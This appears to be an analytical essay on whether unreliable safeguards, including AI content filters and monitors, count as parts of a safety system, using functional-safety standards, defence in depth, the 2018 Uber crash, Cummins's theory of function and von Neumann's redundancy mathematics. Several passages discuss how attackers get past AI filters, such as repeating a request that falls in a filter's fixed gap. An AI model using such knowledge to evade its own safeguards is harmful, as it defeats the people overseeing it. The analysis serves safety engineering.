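# Whether Safeguards That Work Only Some of the Time Count as Components of a Safety System

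## The question and a worked example

A safeguard is anything people put in a system to prevent or limit harm, such as a smoke detector, a circuit breaker, or the software that companies put around an artificial intelligence (AI) system to catch dangerous requests. Hardly any safeguard works every time. Some fail so often that people may doubt they do anything, such as a detector that misses two fires in five or a filter that lets through half of what it should stop. It is not obvious whether such a safeguard is a working part of a safety system or only looks like one. The answer affects what engineers install and how much other people rely on it.

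### Filters, monitors and their errors

The two kinds of safeguard that matter most for AI are filters and monitors. A filter itself blocks any input or output that it classifies as harmful. A monitor watches behaviour and raises an alarm, but this prevents harm only if someone or something else responds.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists the places where a company can monitor a running system and intervene: the hardware, the user's interactions, the text going in and coming out, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). If the company spots a risk, it can log it, flag it, alter or block the content, or shut the system down. Bengio and colleagues judge these tools to be widely used and often effective, but imperfect, especially against attacks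 tailored to defeat them.

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard should act. For example, a request to a chatbot for bomb-making instructions is a demand on its filter, and the filter misses if it lets the request through. The miss probability, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that a safeguard fails to act on a demand. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the safeguard acts when there is no demand, such as when a filter refuses a chemistry student's homework question. An intermittent safeguard acts on some demands but misses a substantial share of them.

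Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. A typical filter scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A filter that blocked everything would miss no harmful requests, but nobody could use the system. Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are many harmless requests. If 9,900 harmless requests arrive for every 100 harmful ones, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests blocks 99 of them, almost as many as the total number of harmful requests.

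A miss probability also means little until one knows what counts as a single demand. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The miss probability is therefore about 50 percent if all ten attempts count as one demand, but about 7 percent if each attempt counts as a demand and the attempts are independent.

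### Two senses of "functional"

The engineering term "functional safety" has a narrower meaning than it suggests, so it does not settle whether an unreliable safeguard is functional. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main general standard on functional safety, IEC 61508, which covers protective systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. In its guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system or equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". The guide's example is an electric motor that might overheat. A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the power is an instance of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation is not, although it may protect against the same hazard, because it does not respond to anything.

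The standard separates what a protective system must do from how likely it is to do it. The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 millimetres or more must cut the power and apply a brake, so that the blade stops within one second. This requirement is the safety function, which engineers derive from an analysis of the hazard. Safety integrity is how certain they need to be that the blade will stop, and it depends on how bad the injury would be and how often somebody lifts the cover. In a later overview, IEC (2022) defines safety integrity as the probability that the system will perform its safety functions under the stated conditions within a stated period.

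On this scheme, a filter that misses half its demands has the same safety function as one that misses one in a thousand, but its safety integrity is poor. So the engineering vocabulary allows for a safeguard that does its job badly, though the standard sets a minimum level of integrity and does not apply to systems that need less. IEC also counts everything necessary to carry out the function as part of the safety-related system, from the sensor to the final actuator, including any critical actions of a human operator. By that rule, an AI monitor and the person who answers its alarms make up one system, which fails if either of them misses.

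Philosophers who write about functions are concerned instead with what a thing is for and what makes that so. A heart pumps blood and makes a thudding noise with every beat, but only pumping is its function, and a theory of function has to explain why. The theory also has to account for failure, since most people would still call a badly failing heart an organ for pumping blood. The philosophical sense of "function" is wider than the engineering one in at least one respect. The motor's insulation has a function in the philosophical sense, because it is there to resist heat, but it contributes nothing to functional safety.

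### Three safeguards in a row

The puzzle is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that people send harmful requests to an AI system, and that each request meets three safeguards in turn, A, B and C. Their miss probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Any one of them can stop a request, and harm follows only if all three miss. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that a request which got past A is no likelier than any other to get past B (real safeguards often break this assumption). Out of 100 harmful requests, this is what happens on average:

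| Safeguard | Miss probability | Requests arriving | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 0.4 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Four requests get through, because 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.04. Without the safeguards all 100 would have done harm, so the three together cut harm 25-fold. (Rearranging them would change how many requests each one stops, but four would still get through.)

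None of the three safeguards is reliable. A, the best of them, fails on one demand in five, and few people would trust a smoke detector that failed that often. C fails half the time. Yet to match the three together, a single safeguard would need a miss probability of 0.04, one-fifth of A's. The reliability of the whole has to come from somewhere, but it is hard to point to a part that has it.

C has a miss probability of 0.5, the same as a coin toss that blocks a request on heads. Replacing C with the coin would leave the 25-fold reduction unchanged. But the coin would also block half of all legitimate requests, because it cannot tell them from harmful ones. A miss probability alone does not distinguish a weak detector from random blocking, so anyone who wants to call C a component needs to know its false alarm rate as well.

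Defence in depth is the old engineering practice of protecting a dangerous system with several fallible layers of safeguards, so that when one fails another can still prevent or limit the harm. The layers should be as independent of one another as possible, and safety should never depend on just one.

The idea matured in the nuclear industry. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to emergency measures outside the plant after a release of radioactive material. Each level comes into play when the one before it has failed. AI developers have since adopted both the term and the reasoning, but in the nuclear tradition each layer is supposed to be good already. The IAEA group makes conservative design and quality assurance prerequisites at every level, and the US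 Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense in depth* rules out exclusive reliance on any layer "no matter how robust". Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, recommend layering for AI because current techniques are all flawed and several together can protect much better than any one. Nuclear practice is therefore a good reason to back up a strong layer, but weaker support for accepting a flimsy layer because there are others.

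### What "counts as a component" could mean

The question of whether C counts as a component of the safety system could mean any of three things, and the answers may differ.

One question is whether C's function is to protect. A smoke detector with a dead battery is still, in some sense, for detecting smoke, although it detects none. Conversely, a company might limit the number of requests per user only to save money, and this might also slow attackers down. Whether protection is then a function of the limit depends on whether a thing's functions come from what it does or from why it is there.

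Another question, about membership, is whether C is part of the mechanism that actually keeps harm down. The detector with the dead battery looks like a poor candidate, whatever its purpose. C looks like a better one, since it stops four requests in every hundred that A and B would have let through. But C also fails half the time, which raises the question of whether something can be a working part of a mechanism when it fails.

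The last is about credit, meaning how much protection, if any, an assessor should attribute to C when deciding whether the system is safe enough. That depends on evidence as well as on what C does. If nobody has measured C's miss probability, or if the figure comes from tests unlike real use, the assessor may be right to give C no credit even though it stops requests every day.

Much disagreement about partial safeguards comes from confusing three different claims. "C is not a real safeguard" may mean that nobody designed C for the purpose, that C makes no difference, or that nobody should rely on C. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

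### Ignoring a partial safeguard, and trusting it too much

Leaving C out of a calculation is often harmless. An assessor who credits only A and B will expect eight harmful requests in a hundred to get through when the true figure is four, so the estimate is too cautious. But if someone takes "no credit" to mean "no use" and removes C to save money or spare users its false alarms, the number that get through doubles from four to eight. The IAEA group warned against a related mistake when it wrote that having several elements of defence in depth does not justify running a plant with one of them absent.

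Too much trust in C also does damage, in a different way. If people assume the problem is under control because C is in place, and they let A and B lapse, 50 requests in a hundred get through. C still works as well as it did before, and the harm comes from people dropping A and B.

Both mistakes occurred in one crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

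The car was a Volvo that came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up switched this off whenever the self-driving system took over. The companies' reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not choose between two sets of commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the driver did nothing. The braking prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. Volvo was simulating its own product with ideal sensors, so 17 in 20 is not a measured success rate. But the braking could have performed much worse than that and still been worth having. The NTSB concluded that switching it off without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety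 redundancy", and Uber later made it available during self-driving.

Uber's own software could also brake, up to a limit. When it detected an emergency, however, it did not brake for the first second, because Uber was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. It sounded no alert when that second began. On the night of the crash, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded an alert one second later, with 0.2 seconds left.

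The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, whom Uber had made the main defence in an emergency. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the six seconds before the crash, and for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention among people who monitor a machine that rarely fails, and found that Uber had not done enough to recognise or counter the risk. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. People who rarely need to intervene are likely to be worse at it when they do, so the operator's miss probability depended partly on how well the rest of the system usually worked.

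The same thing can happen when people supervise AI. Bengio and colleagues describe "automation bias", a tendency of human overseers to trust an AI system more than it deserves. They add that decisions often come too fast for a person to check, as in a chat service with millions of users. A company that treats its human reviewers as a dependable last layer may be making the same mistake as Uber.

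## Three ways of working only some of the time

Safeguard A stops 80 percent of the harmful requests that reach it. At least three patterns of failure would produce that figure, and each needs a different repair.

A may fail at random, stopping each request with probability 0.8 regardless of what happened before. A monitor built on a large language model (LLM) can behave roughly like this. An LLM is a program that writes text by picking each word partly at random, so the monitor may classify the same request differently on a second run.

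Safeguard A may instead have a fixed gap, stopping the same four-fifths of harmful requests every time and missing the rest. Any program that always gives the same answer to the same request has this pattern.

Or A may have off periods. It stops everything while it is on, but it is off or working badly a fifth of the time. The operator of the Uber test car, who often looked down towards her phone, was a safeguard of this sort.

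### Ten harmful requests

Suppose somebody sends ten harmful requests. If A has an independent 0.8 chance of stopping each one, it stops all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 0.89.

If A has a fixed gap and the sender repeats a single request ten times, the chance that it gets through at least once stays at 0.2, because a request in the gap gets through every time and a request outside it never does. If the sender tries ten different requests, drawn at random from everything people send, the chance that at least one gets through returns to 0.89, because each of them might fall in the gap.

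When a safeguard has off periods, the chance that any request gets through depends on when the requests are sent. If A is off on one day in five, at random, ten requests on the same day all meet A in the same state, so the probability that any get through is 0.2. One request a day for ten days raises that probability to 0.89, while two bursts of five on different days give 1 − 0.8^2, or 0.36. If A is instead off every fifth day on a regular schedule, exactly two of ten daily requests will get through.

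| How A fails | The ten requests | At least one gets through | All ten get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance | Any | 0.89 | 1 in 10 million |
| Fixed gap | The same one repeated | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fixed gap | Different ones at random | 0.89 | 1 in 10 million |
| Random off days | All on one day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random off days | One a day | 0.89 | 1 in 10 million |

In every row, an average of two requests in ten get through, but the rows differ in how the misses cluster. If a single miss is enough to do the damage, a safeguard that misses now and then is worse than one that rarely fails but fails completely. It is better if the system can absorb a few misses but not ten at once.

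A safeguard that works badly part of the time falls in between. If A misses 10 percent of requests on most days and 60 percent on one day in five, its overall miss probability is still 0.2, and the probability that at least one of ten requests sent on the same day gets through is 0.72.

Bunching can also mislead testers. If A has off days, it has a 0.8 chance of passing a one-day test perfectly, however many requests the test contains. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independent results can make software assessments extremely optimistic for a similar reason.

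The figure of 0.2 for off periods also depends on when harmful requests arrive. If off days bring four times as many harmful requests as other days, half of all harmful requests arrive on off days, and the miss probability is 0.5. This could easily happen with a filter that fails under heavy traffic.

The best fix depends on the pattern of failure. If A has a fresh chance of catching a request each time it runs, running it twice on every request and blocking whatever either run catches would cut the miss probability to 0.04. That is as low as with A, B and C together, though it would cause more false alarms. If A has a fixed gap, the second run would catch nothing new. A second run also wouldn't help while A is off, when the remedy is to notice the problem and turn A back on.

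The same arithmetic applies to all three safeguards in a row, which together let through four harmful requests in a hundred. If each safeguard fails at random, independently on each attempt, somebody who sends the same request ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.96^10, or about 0.34. If all three have fixed gaps, so that they miss the same requests every time, the probability stays at 0.04.

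### Random failures, systematic failures and software

Functional safety engineers sort failures differently, by cause. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions of the only two kinds that IEC 61508 recognises. One is random hardware failure, which happens at a random time because a part has degraded. Engineers can't predict when a particular sensor will break, but they can predict fairly accurately how many of a thousand will break in a year.

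Every other failure is systematic. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its definition from the standard, defines such a failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can eliminate. Ordinary repairs usually leave the cause in place, and an engineer can trigger the failure deliberately by recreating the cause.

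A systematic failure often produces a fixed gap. A random hardware failure usually produces an off period that begins at a random time, rather than a fresh chance on every demand, because a broken sensor, for example, tends to stay broken until somebody replaces it. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an oil-drilling definition, allows for exceptions in which a random failure depends on the demand rather than on time. It also counts human lapses from tiredness or inattention as random.

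An LLM monitor that misjudges a request on one run and judges it correctly on the next fits neither of the standard's categories well. No hardware has broken, so the failure must be systematic, yet repeating the circumstances does not reliably reproduce it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a related problem with components that learn from data, which can give wrong outputs even if their engineers followed a sound process throughout. The paper concludes that such components could not directly meet the functional safety standards of the time.

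Conventional software does not wear out, and if it fails on an input once, it will fail whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Some engineers have therefore concluded that it makes no sense to give software a failure probability. The software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood answered them in a message reproduced by Jensen (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Littlewood accepted that software fails systematically, but pointed out that nobody knows when it will next receive an input that makes it fail, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the world outside the program.

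Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets this out as a sum. In simplified notation:

Miss probability = Σ O(x) × P(x)

The sum runs over every possible demand x. P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x. O(x) is 1 if the software fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. For a filter with a fixed gap, the program determines every O(x), and the people who send requests determine every P(x). So if A is such a filter, its miss probability of 0.2 is the total probability of the requests in its gap.

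The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

The standard is more pessimistic than Littlewood about measuring systematic failures. According to a note that Ladkin quotes, engineers cannot accurately quantify the rate of these failures because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Littlewood thought they could measure it under certain conditions. Zhao's sum shows that, in the simplest case, the assessor must know how often each kind of demand will occur or be able to sample demands in the same proportions. A deterministic filter can have a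 valid miss probability when this condition is met, but otherwise the standard's pessimism seems right.

### A different rate for every class of request

The rate depends on the class of demands one considers. Suppose that four-fifths of the harmful requests A receives are about weapons and one-fifth are about fraud, and that A misses 5 percent of the weapons requests and 80 percent of the fraud requests. Its overall miss probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.2. If another company installs the same filter, but its harmful requests are half about weapons and half about fraud, the miss probability there is 0.425.

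Zhao gives the example of GPT-4o, an LLM that scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. On a simple weighted average, a user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second could expect a score of about 87 percent, and a user with the opposite mix about 59 percent.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates it with a man's probability of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups, so it is unclear which proportion is his probability. Choosing the narrowest group does not help much, because that group contains only him. Likewise, the narrowest class for a deterministic filter is a single exact request, for which the miss probability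 is either 0 or 1.

Zhao's solution is to state the users and conditions that each reliability figure covers, rather than look for a single figure. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to install A, because they need a figure for the demands that A will face where they install it. The 0.2 measured at the first company is the wrong number for the second, however careful the measurement. An average over a company's users can still hide a group for whom A hardly works.

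A person who asks the same question twice in slightly different words may be giving the software two different inputs. Zhao cites an experiment in which format changes that preserved meaning moved one LLM's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A filter that always misses certain exact texts can therefore have something closer to a new chance of catching the same request each time someone rewords it.

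### What an 80 percent capacity is

A stochastic capacity is an ability to produce an effect with some probability below one. If A has such a capacity, the 0.8 could mean several things.

The probability of 0.8 could be a propensity, which is a physical tendency of a certain strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think of a propensity as a tendency to produce a result on a single occasion, and others as a tendency to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions. The single-occasion version suits a fresh chance, since A then has a tendency of strength 0.8 to stop each particular request. It does not suit a fixed gap, because a deterministic filter is certain either to stop a given request or to miss it. Any propensity of 0.8 in that case belongs to the filter together with the people who send the requests. The philosopher Karl Popper took a similar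 view of dice, attributing the propensity to the whole arrangement for throwing a die, whereas Charles Sanders Peirce had attributed it to the die. Critics complain that calling the tendency a "propensity" does little to explain it, and that nobody can test a claim about one occasion.

The 0.8 could instead be a frequency. In the simplest version, it is the proportion of past demands on which A succeeded. But then a filter that has faced one demand has a success probability of either 0 or 1, and a filter that has faced none has no success probability. This is awkward for safeguards such as emergency shutdowns, which may never face a real emergency. Some frequentists therefore define the probability as the proportion of successes there would be if the demands went on forever, but no safeguard will face such a series.

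The 0.8 could instead measure someone's ignorance. An engineer who has read the filter's code and seen the request may be certain whether the filter will stop it, while a colleague who has seen neither is 80 percent confident that it will. The filter is the same for both, so on this reading the 0.8 describes the colleague's evidence and not a capacity of A.

Partial success may not always come from our ignorance of what determines each outcome. The mechanism by which nerve cells release chemical signals fails more often than it succeeds. Krickel reports in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* that the philosopher Jim Bogen saw no reason to assume that more knowledge of such mechanisms would always reveal a strict regularity, and called that assumption an "article of faith". Computers give Bogen's view less support. An LLM's "random" choices usually come from a formula,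 so anyone who knew the formula's starting number and the exact computation could in principle predict them.

In *Function and Probability*, Longy (2006) makes a definite probability of success part of having a function. A useful test from the paper is whether a probability is "perspectival", meaning that it merely reflects what somebody happens to know. A 39-year-old woman in Paris has some probability of being pregnant, given the rate for women of her age there, but a scan could replace that number with a certainty. Longy thinks dice can be different, because even if physicists could predict a short roll from the exact position and force of the throw, human hands could not control the throw that finely. A probability of one-sixth for each face would therefore remain an objective fact about dice in human games.

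By that standard, a deterministic filter's figure of 0.8 can be a real feature of the filter in use, as long as people cannot tell which of their requests fall in the gap. This seems the best way to understand the capacity of most filters. It requires no randomness inside the filter, and it explains why the figure depends on who is using the system.

### Whether A could have stopped what it missed

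Suppose safeguard A lets a harmful request through, and its maker insists that A can stop such requests. If A has a fresh chance of success each time, and that chance is a propensity, the maker is right even about this request. A could have stopped it in exactly the same circumstances, and failed by bad luck.

If A has a fixed gap, it could not have stopped that request and would miss it again tomorrow. The maker can truthfully say only that A stops four-fifths of harmful requests, or that it would have stopped a different one. The four-fifths figure describes harmful requests as a class, so it doesn't show whether A could have stopped any particular one. If A has off periods, the maker can say that A would have stopped the request had it been on. But a smoke detector without a battery would also have worked if it had one, and it gives no protection without it.

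If the 0.8 measures ignorance, it supports only the claim that, as far as anyone knew beforehand, A might have stopped the request. Anyone who later learns that the request falls in A's fixed gap has to withdraw even that claim.

Determinism is also a problem for the strong claim about the fresh chance. The philosopher David Lewis held that a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1. Barry Loewer disagrees, arguing that the laws of a deterministic world can include probabilities for its starting conditions. Even if Loewer is right, a chance that comes from varying the starting conditions does not show that A could have stopped the request with everything exactly as it was.

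The weaker claim is enough for deciding whether to install A. A company that expects a thousand harmful requests wants to know how many A will stop, and stopping 800 is a good result even if A was certain to miss the other 200. The stronger claim matters more when people investigate a particular miss. If the miss was bad luck, A may need no correction, but if it came from a fixed gap, it will recur until somebody changes the filter.

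### When somebody chooses the inputs

Longy imagines a gambler with a bionic arm that controls the throw well enough to land a die on a chosen face. The die has not changed, but the probability of rolling that face is no longer one-sixth. Similarly, a safeguard's probability of working can change when the sender wants a harmful request to pass.

A's miss probability of 0.2 is an average over ordinary requests. Someone who tries different requests at random needs five attempts, on average, to find one that passes. If A misses at random on each attempt, the next success will take another five attempts on average. If A has a fixed gap, the same request will pass every time from then on, so A's miss probability against that person is 1. Anyone who learns when A's off periods occur gains a similar advantage.

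Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, distinguishes two problems with applying a probability to new conditions. The probability may change, as when a mechanical part carries a heavier load than it did in the laboratory. Or the probability may no longer exist, and Schäbe's example is a hacker attacking a system. Jensen makes a similar objection about war, where the causes of software failure are irregular and depend on one another, and argues that ordinary probability models lose too much.

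Schäbe's second claim is stronger than it needs to be. One can still ask what share of a given group of attackers get past A with a given number of attempts and a given amount of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 update gives a rate of this kind, finding that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. But that rate applies only to those attackers, and it could rise as soon as one of them learns something and tells the others. Nobody can calculate it from A's record with ordinary requests.

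A weak detector can do worse than a coin toss against an attacker who knows its gaps. C and a coin both miss half of ordinary harmful requests. But if C has a fixed gap and the attacker knows a request that falls in it, the attacker can send that request every time and C will never stop it, while the coin would still stop it half the time.

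## Function as a contribution to what a system can do

One question about C was whether its function is to protect. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. On this theory, the answer depends only on what C can do and how it fits into the system, not on who installed it or why.

Earlier philosophers had mostly assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Ernest Nagel, for example, took "the function of chlorophyll is to enable photosynthesis" to mean that plants cannot photosynthesise without it. Cummins objected that many parts with functions are unnecessary. His left kidney removed waste from his blood, but he could have managed with only the right one. If only necessary parts had functions, neither kidney would have a function. That rule would be absurd for safeguards,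 because engineers who practise defence in depth try to avoid depending on any single layer.

Cummins used functions to explain what a larger system can do. The heart's pumping helps explain how blood circulates in vertebrates, but not why vertebrates have hearts.

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

A functional analysis, in Cummins's sense, explains a capacity of a whole system. The analyst breaks that capacity into simpler capacities of the parts, then shows how the organisation of the parts produces the capacity of the whole. Cummins's example is an assembly line, which can make its product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker may also be able to sing, but singing is not that worker's function on the line because it does not help explain how the line makes its product.

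According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Cummins's later work includes a further stage after drawing the flowchart, in which the analyst shows that a real structure has each of the capacities in the analysis. If a company's diagram includes a box marked "human review" but nobody reads the flagged messages, the box does not help explain what the system can do.

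Cummins's definition of function, in slightly simplified notation, has two conditions. A part x has the function of doing F in a system S, relative to an analysis of S's capacity to do G, if and only if:

- x can do F in S; and
- the analysis adequately and appropriately explains how S can do G, partly by citing x's ability to do F.

The words "relative to an analysis" mean that a part can have different functions in different explanations. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the body transports oxygen, but it might function as a noise-maker in an explanation of why a listener feels calm. People usually leave the explanation unstated because everyone knows which one they mean.

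The word "appropriately" is there to exclude pointless analyses. Cummins imagines someone explaining the overall noise of the circulatory system. Each part makes its own sound, the sounds combine, and the heart supplies the throb. All of this is true, but it hardly shows that the heart's function is to throb audibly. Cummins therefore gives three criteria for how much interest an analysis has:

- how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity of the whole;
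- how different in kind they are from it; and
- how complex the organisation is that connects them.

An explanation of how units that only store ones and zeros can together solve logic problems does well on all three. The explanation of circulatory noise does badly, because it explains a sound in terms of other sounds. Cummins accepts that there is no sharp line between the two, so it makes more sense to talk of functions in some cases than in others.

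### Analysing the three safeguards

To analyse A, B and C, one first has to choose a capacity of the whole system. "Stops every harmful request" will not do, because the system lacks that capacity. "Can stop a harmful request" is true, but it is also true of a coin toss. The capacity that needs explaining has a number in it: the system lets through at most 4 percent of harmful requests. (As with any miss probability, this holds only for a particular mix of requests.)

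A can stop 80 percent of the harmful requests that reach it, B 60 percent and C 50 percent. They are organised in series, and any of them can block a request without the others. If their misses are independent, these capacities and this organisation explain why only 4 percent of harmful requests get through. C is as necessary to the explanation as A, because 8 percent would get through without C. So C has the function of stopping half of the harmful requests that reach it, even though it misses the other half.

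Cummins did not have cases like this in mind. He describes a disposition as a lawlike regularity, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve whenever it is in water, but C blocks only some harmful requests. Still, it seems harmless to let the regularity be statistical, because the calculation of the 4 percent uses only C's rate and its independence from the others.

A safeguard can have a function at any failure rate below 100 percent. If it misses a share *m* of the requests that reach it, it multiplies the number getting through by *m*, which lowers that number whenever *m* is below 1. For example, a fourth safeguard that misses 99 percent of what reaches it would reduce the share of requests the system lets through from 4 percent to 3.96 percent. It would have a function relative to the capacity to let through at most 3.96 percent. It would have none relative to the capacity to let through at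 most 4 percent, because A, B and C already explain that capacity, and all three would still be needed for it with the fourth in place.

If the capacity is instead to let through at most 10 percent, A and B together are enough, and so are A and C. The system could lose either B or C, but not both, since A alone lets through 20 percent. As with the two kidneys, neither is necessary, but each has a role in a good explanation of how the system could meet the target, so each has a function.

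### High reliability from low

The analysis of the three safeguards looks weak by Cummins's criteria. Each part does the same kind of thing as the whole, which is to block harmful requests. The parts are not obviously simpler than the whole, and a single sentence can describe how they fit together.

The system is reliable although its parts are not, and its organisation explains why. If the company blocked a request only when at least two of the same three safeguards objected, the system would let through 30 percent of harmful requests. That is worse than A alone, because B and C often both miss a harmful request that A catches. If all three had to object, it would let through 76 percent. An assembly line works in this last way, since every station has to succeed. With stations as reliable as A, B and C, it would finish only 24 products in a hundred. The parts are the same throughout, so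 only their organisation can explain why the system stops 96 percent of harmful requests rather than 70 or 24. The analysis is therefore worth giving, although it explains less than the analysis of a computer.

There is a well-developed mathematics of this kind of gain. The mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that each sometimes give the wrong output. He treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration", and not as an accident from outside. His simplest method is to give the same data to three identical machines and accept the majority's answer. If each machine errs with probability η, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two machines err or all three do:

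3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

When η is 0.1, this comes to 0.028, so a majority vote of three machines that each err 10 percent of the time is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, provided that the vote counter never makes a mistake.

A vote reduces errors in both directions. Suppose three filters each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and wrongly block 10 percent of harmless ones, all independently:

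| Rule for blocking a request | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one filter objects | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A, B and C follow the first rule, which produces few misses but many false alarms. The vote produces fewer of both than a single filter.

The vote-counter can also fail. If it gives the wrong result with probability ε, von Neumann's formula for the overall error becomes:

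ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When machines err 10 percent of the time, a counter that errs 1 percent of the time raises their joint error from 2.8 to 3.7 percent. A counter that errs 10 percent of the time raises it to 12.2 percent, which is worse than using a single machine. Von Neumann also considered votes whose results feed into further votes. If the counters err at least one time in six, the error drifts towards 50 percent, where the output carries no information. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the difficulty to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

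If a machine's answer comes out of a single final component, the machine cannot be more reliable than that component. Suppose A, B and C are monitors that all send their alarms to one person, who overlooks 10 percent of the incidents they report. The system then misses 13.6 percent of incidents instead of 4 percent, and even perfect monitors could not bring the figure below 10 percent. Three filters that can each block a request directly do not have this limit.

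Von Neumann got around this by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines instead of one. If nearly all the lines are on, the message is "yes", and if nearly all are off, it is "no". Extra components take majority votes among small groups of lines, which brings stray lines back into agreement with the rest. If 20 percent of the lines are wrong and the voting components work perfectly, one round leaves about 10 percent wrong and a second about 3 percent. The lines have to be shuffled between rounds because lines that branch from the same source are wrong together, so a vote among them would correct nothing.

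Building a reliable machine from unreliable components takes a huge number of parts. In an example that Shannon reports, von Neumann started with components that err once in 200 operations and used 60,000 times as many as a machine of perfect components would need. This reduced the error probability to 10⁻²⁰. On reasonable assumptions, a machine as complex and fast as the brain could then run for a hundred years with about one error.

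*Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) proved a similar result for relays, which are electrically operated switches. With enough relays in the right arrangement, a circuit can be as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable the relays are. For example, suppose four relays each close 90 percent of the time when they should and 10 percent of the time when they should not. Two are connected in a row, so that current flows only if both close, and the other two form an identical pair alongside the first. This circuit fails to close only 3.6 percent of the time when it should close, and closes only 2 percent of the time when it should not.

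If the relays closed equally often in both cases, no arrangement of them would help. Such a relay is like the coin that blocks half of all requests, harmful or not. A weak detector is different because its output carries some information, which a suitable arrangement can build up. That is a good reason to count weak parts as contributors, but not to prefer them. Lyons (1962) recommended redundancy in computers as a supplement to reliable components and simple design, not as a replacement.

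### Accidents that lower the risk

The most common complaint about Cummins's theory is that it attributes functions to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so under the theory it seems to have a function.

Safety systems also have accidental benefits of this sort. Suppose the server that runs the AI system crashes one day in ten and stays down until the next morning. No harmful requests get through on those days, so the overall share that gets through falls from 4 percent to 3.6 percent. But it would be odd to conclude that the crashes have the function of protecting the public.

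Cummins replies that a part's effect is a function only relative to the capacity people want to explain, and that some explanations are uninteresting. Explaining how the crash stops harmful requests may well be one of these, since it stops them by stopping everything, and the organisation of parts plays no role. But critics find the appeal to interest vague, and relying on it here is awkward because A, B and C only just passed the same test. The philosopher Paul Davies proposed a stricter rule, that a part's effects count as functions only within a hierarchically organised system. This rule excludes the heartbeat's vibration of the breastbone, which contributes to nothing larger. It less clearly excludes the crash, which does reduce the number of harmful requests that get through.

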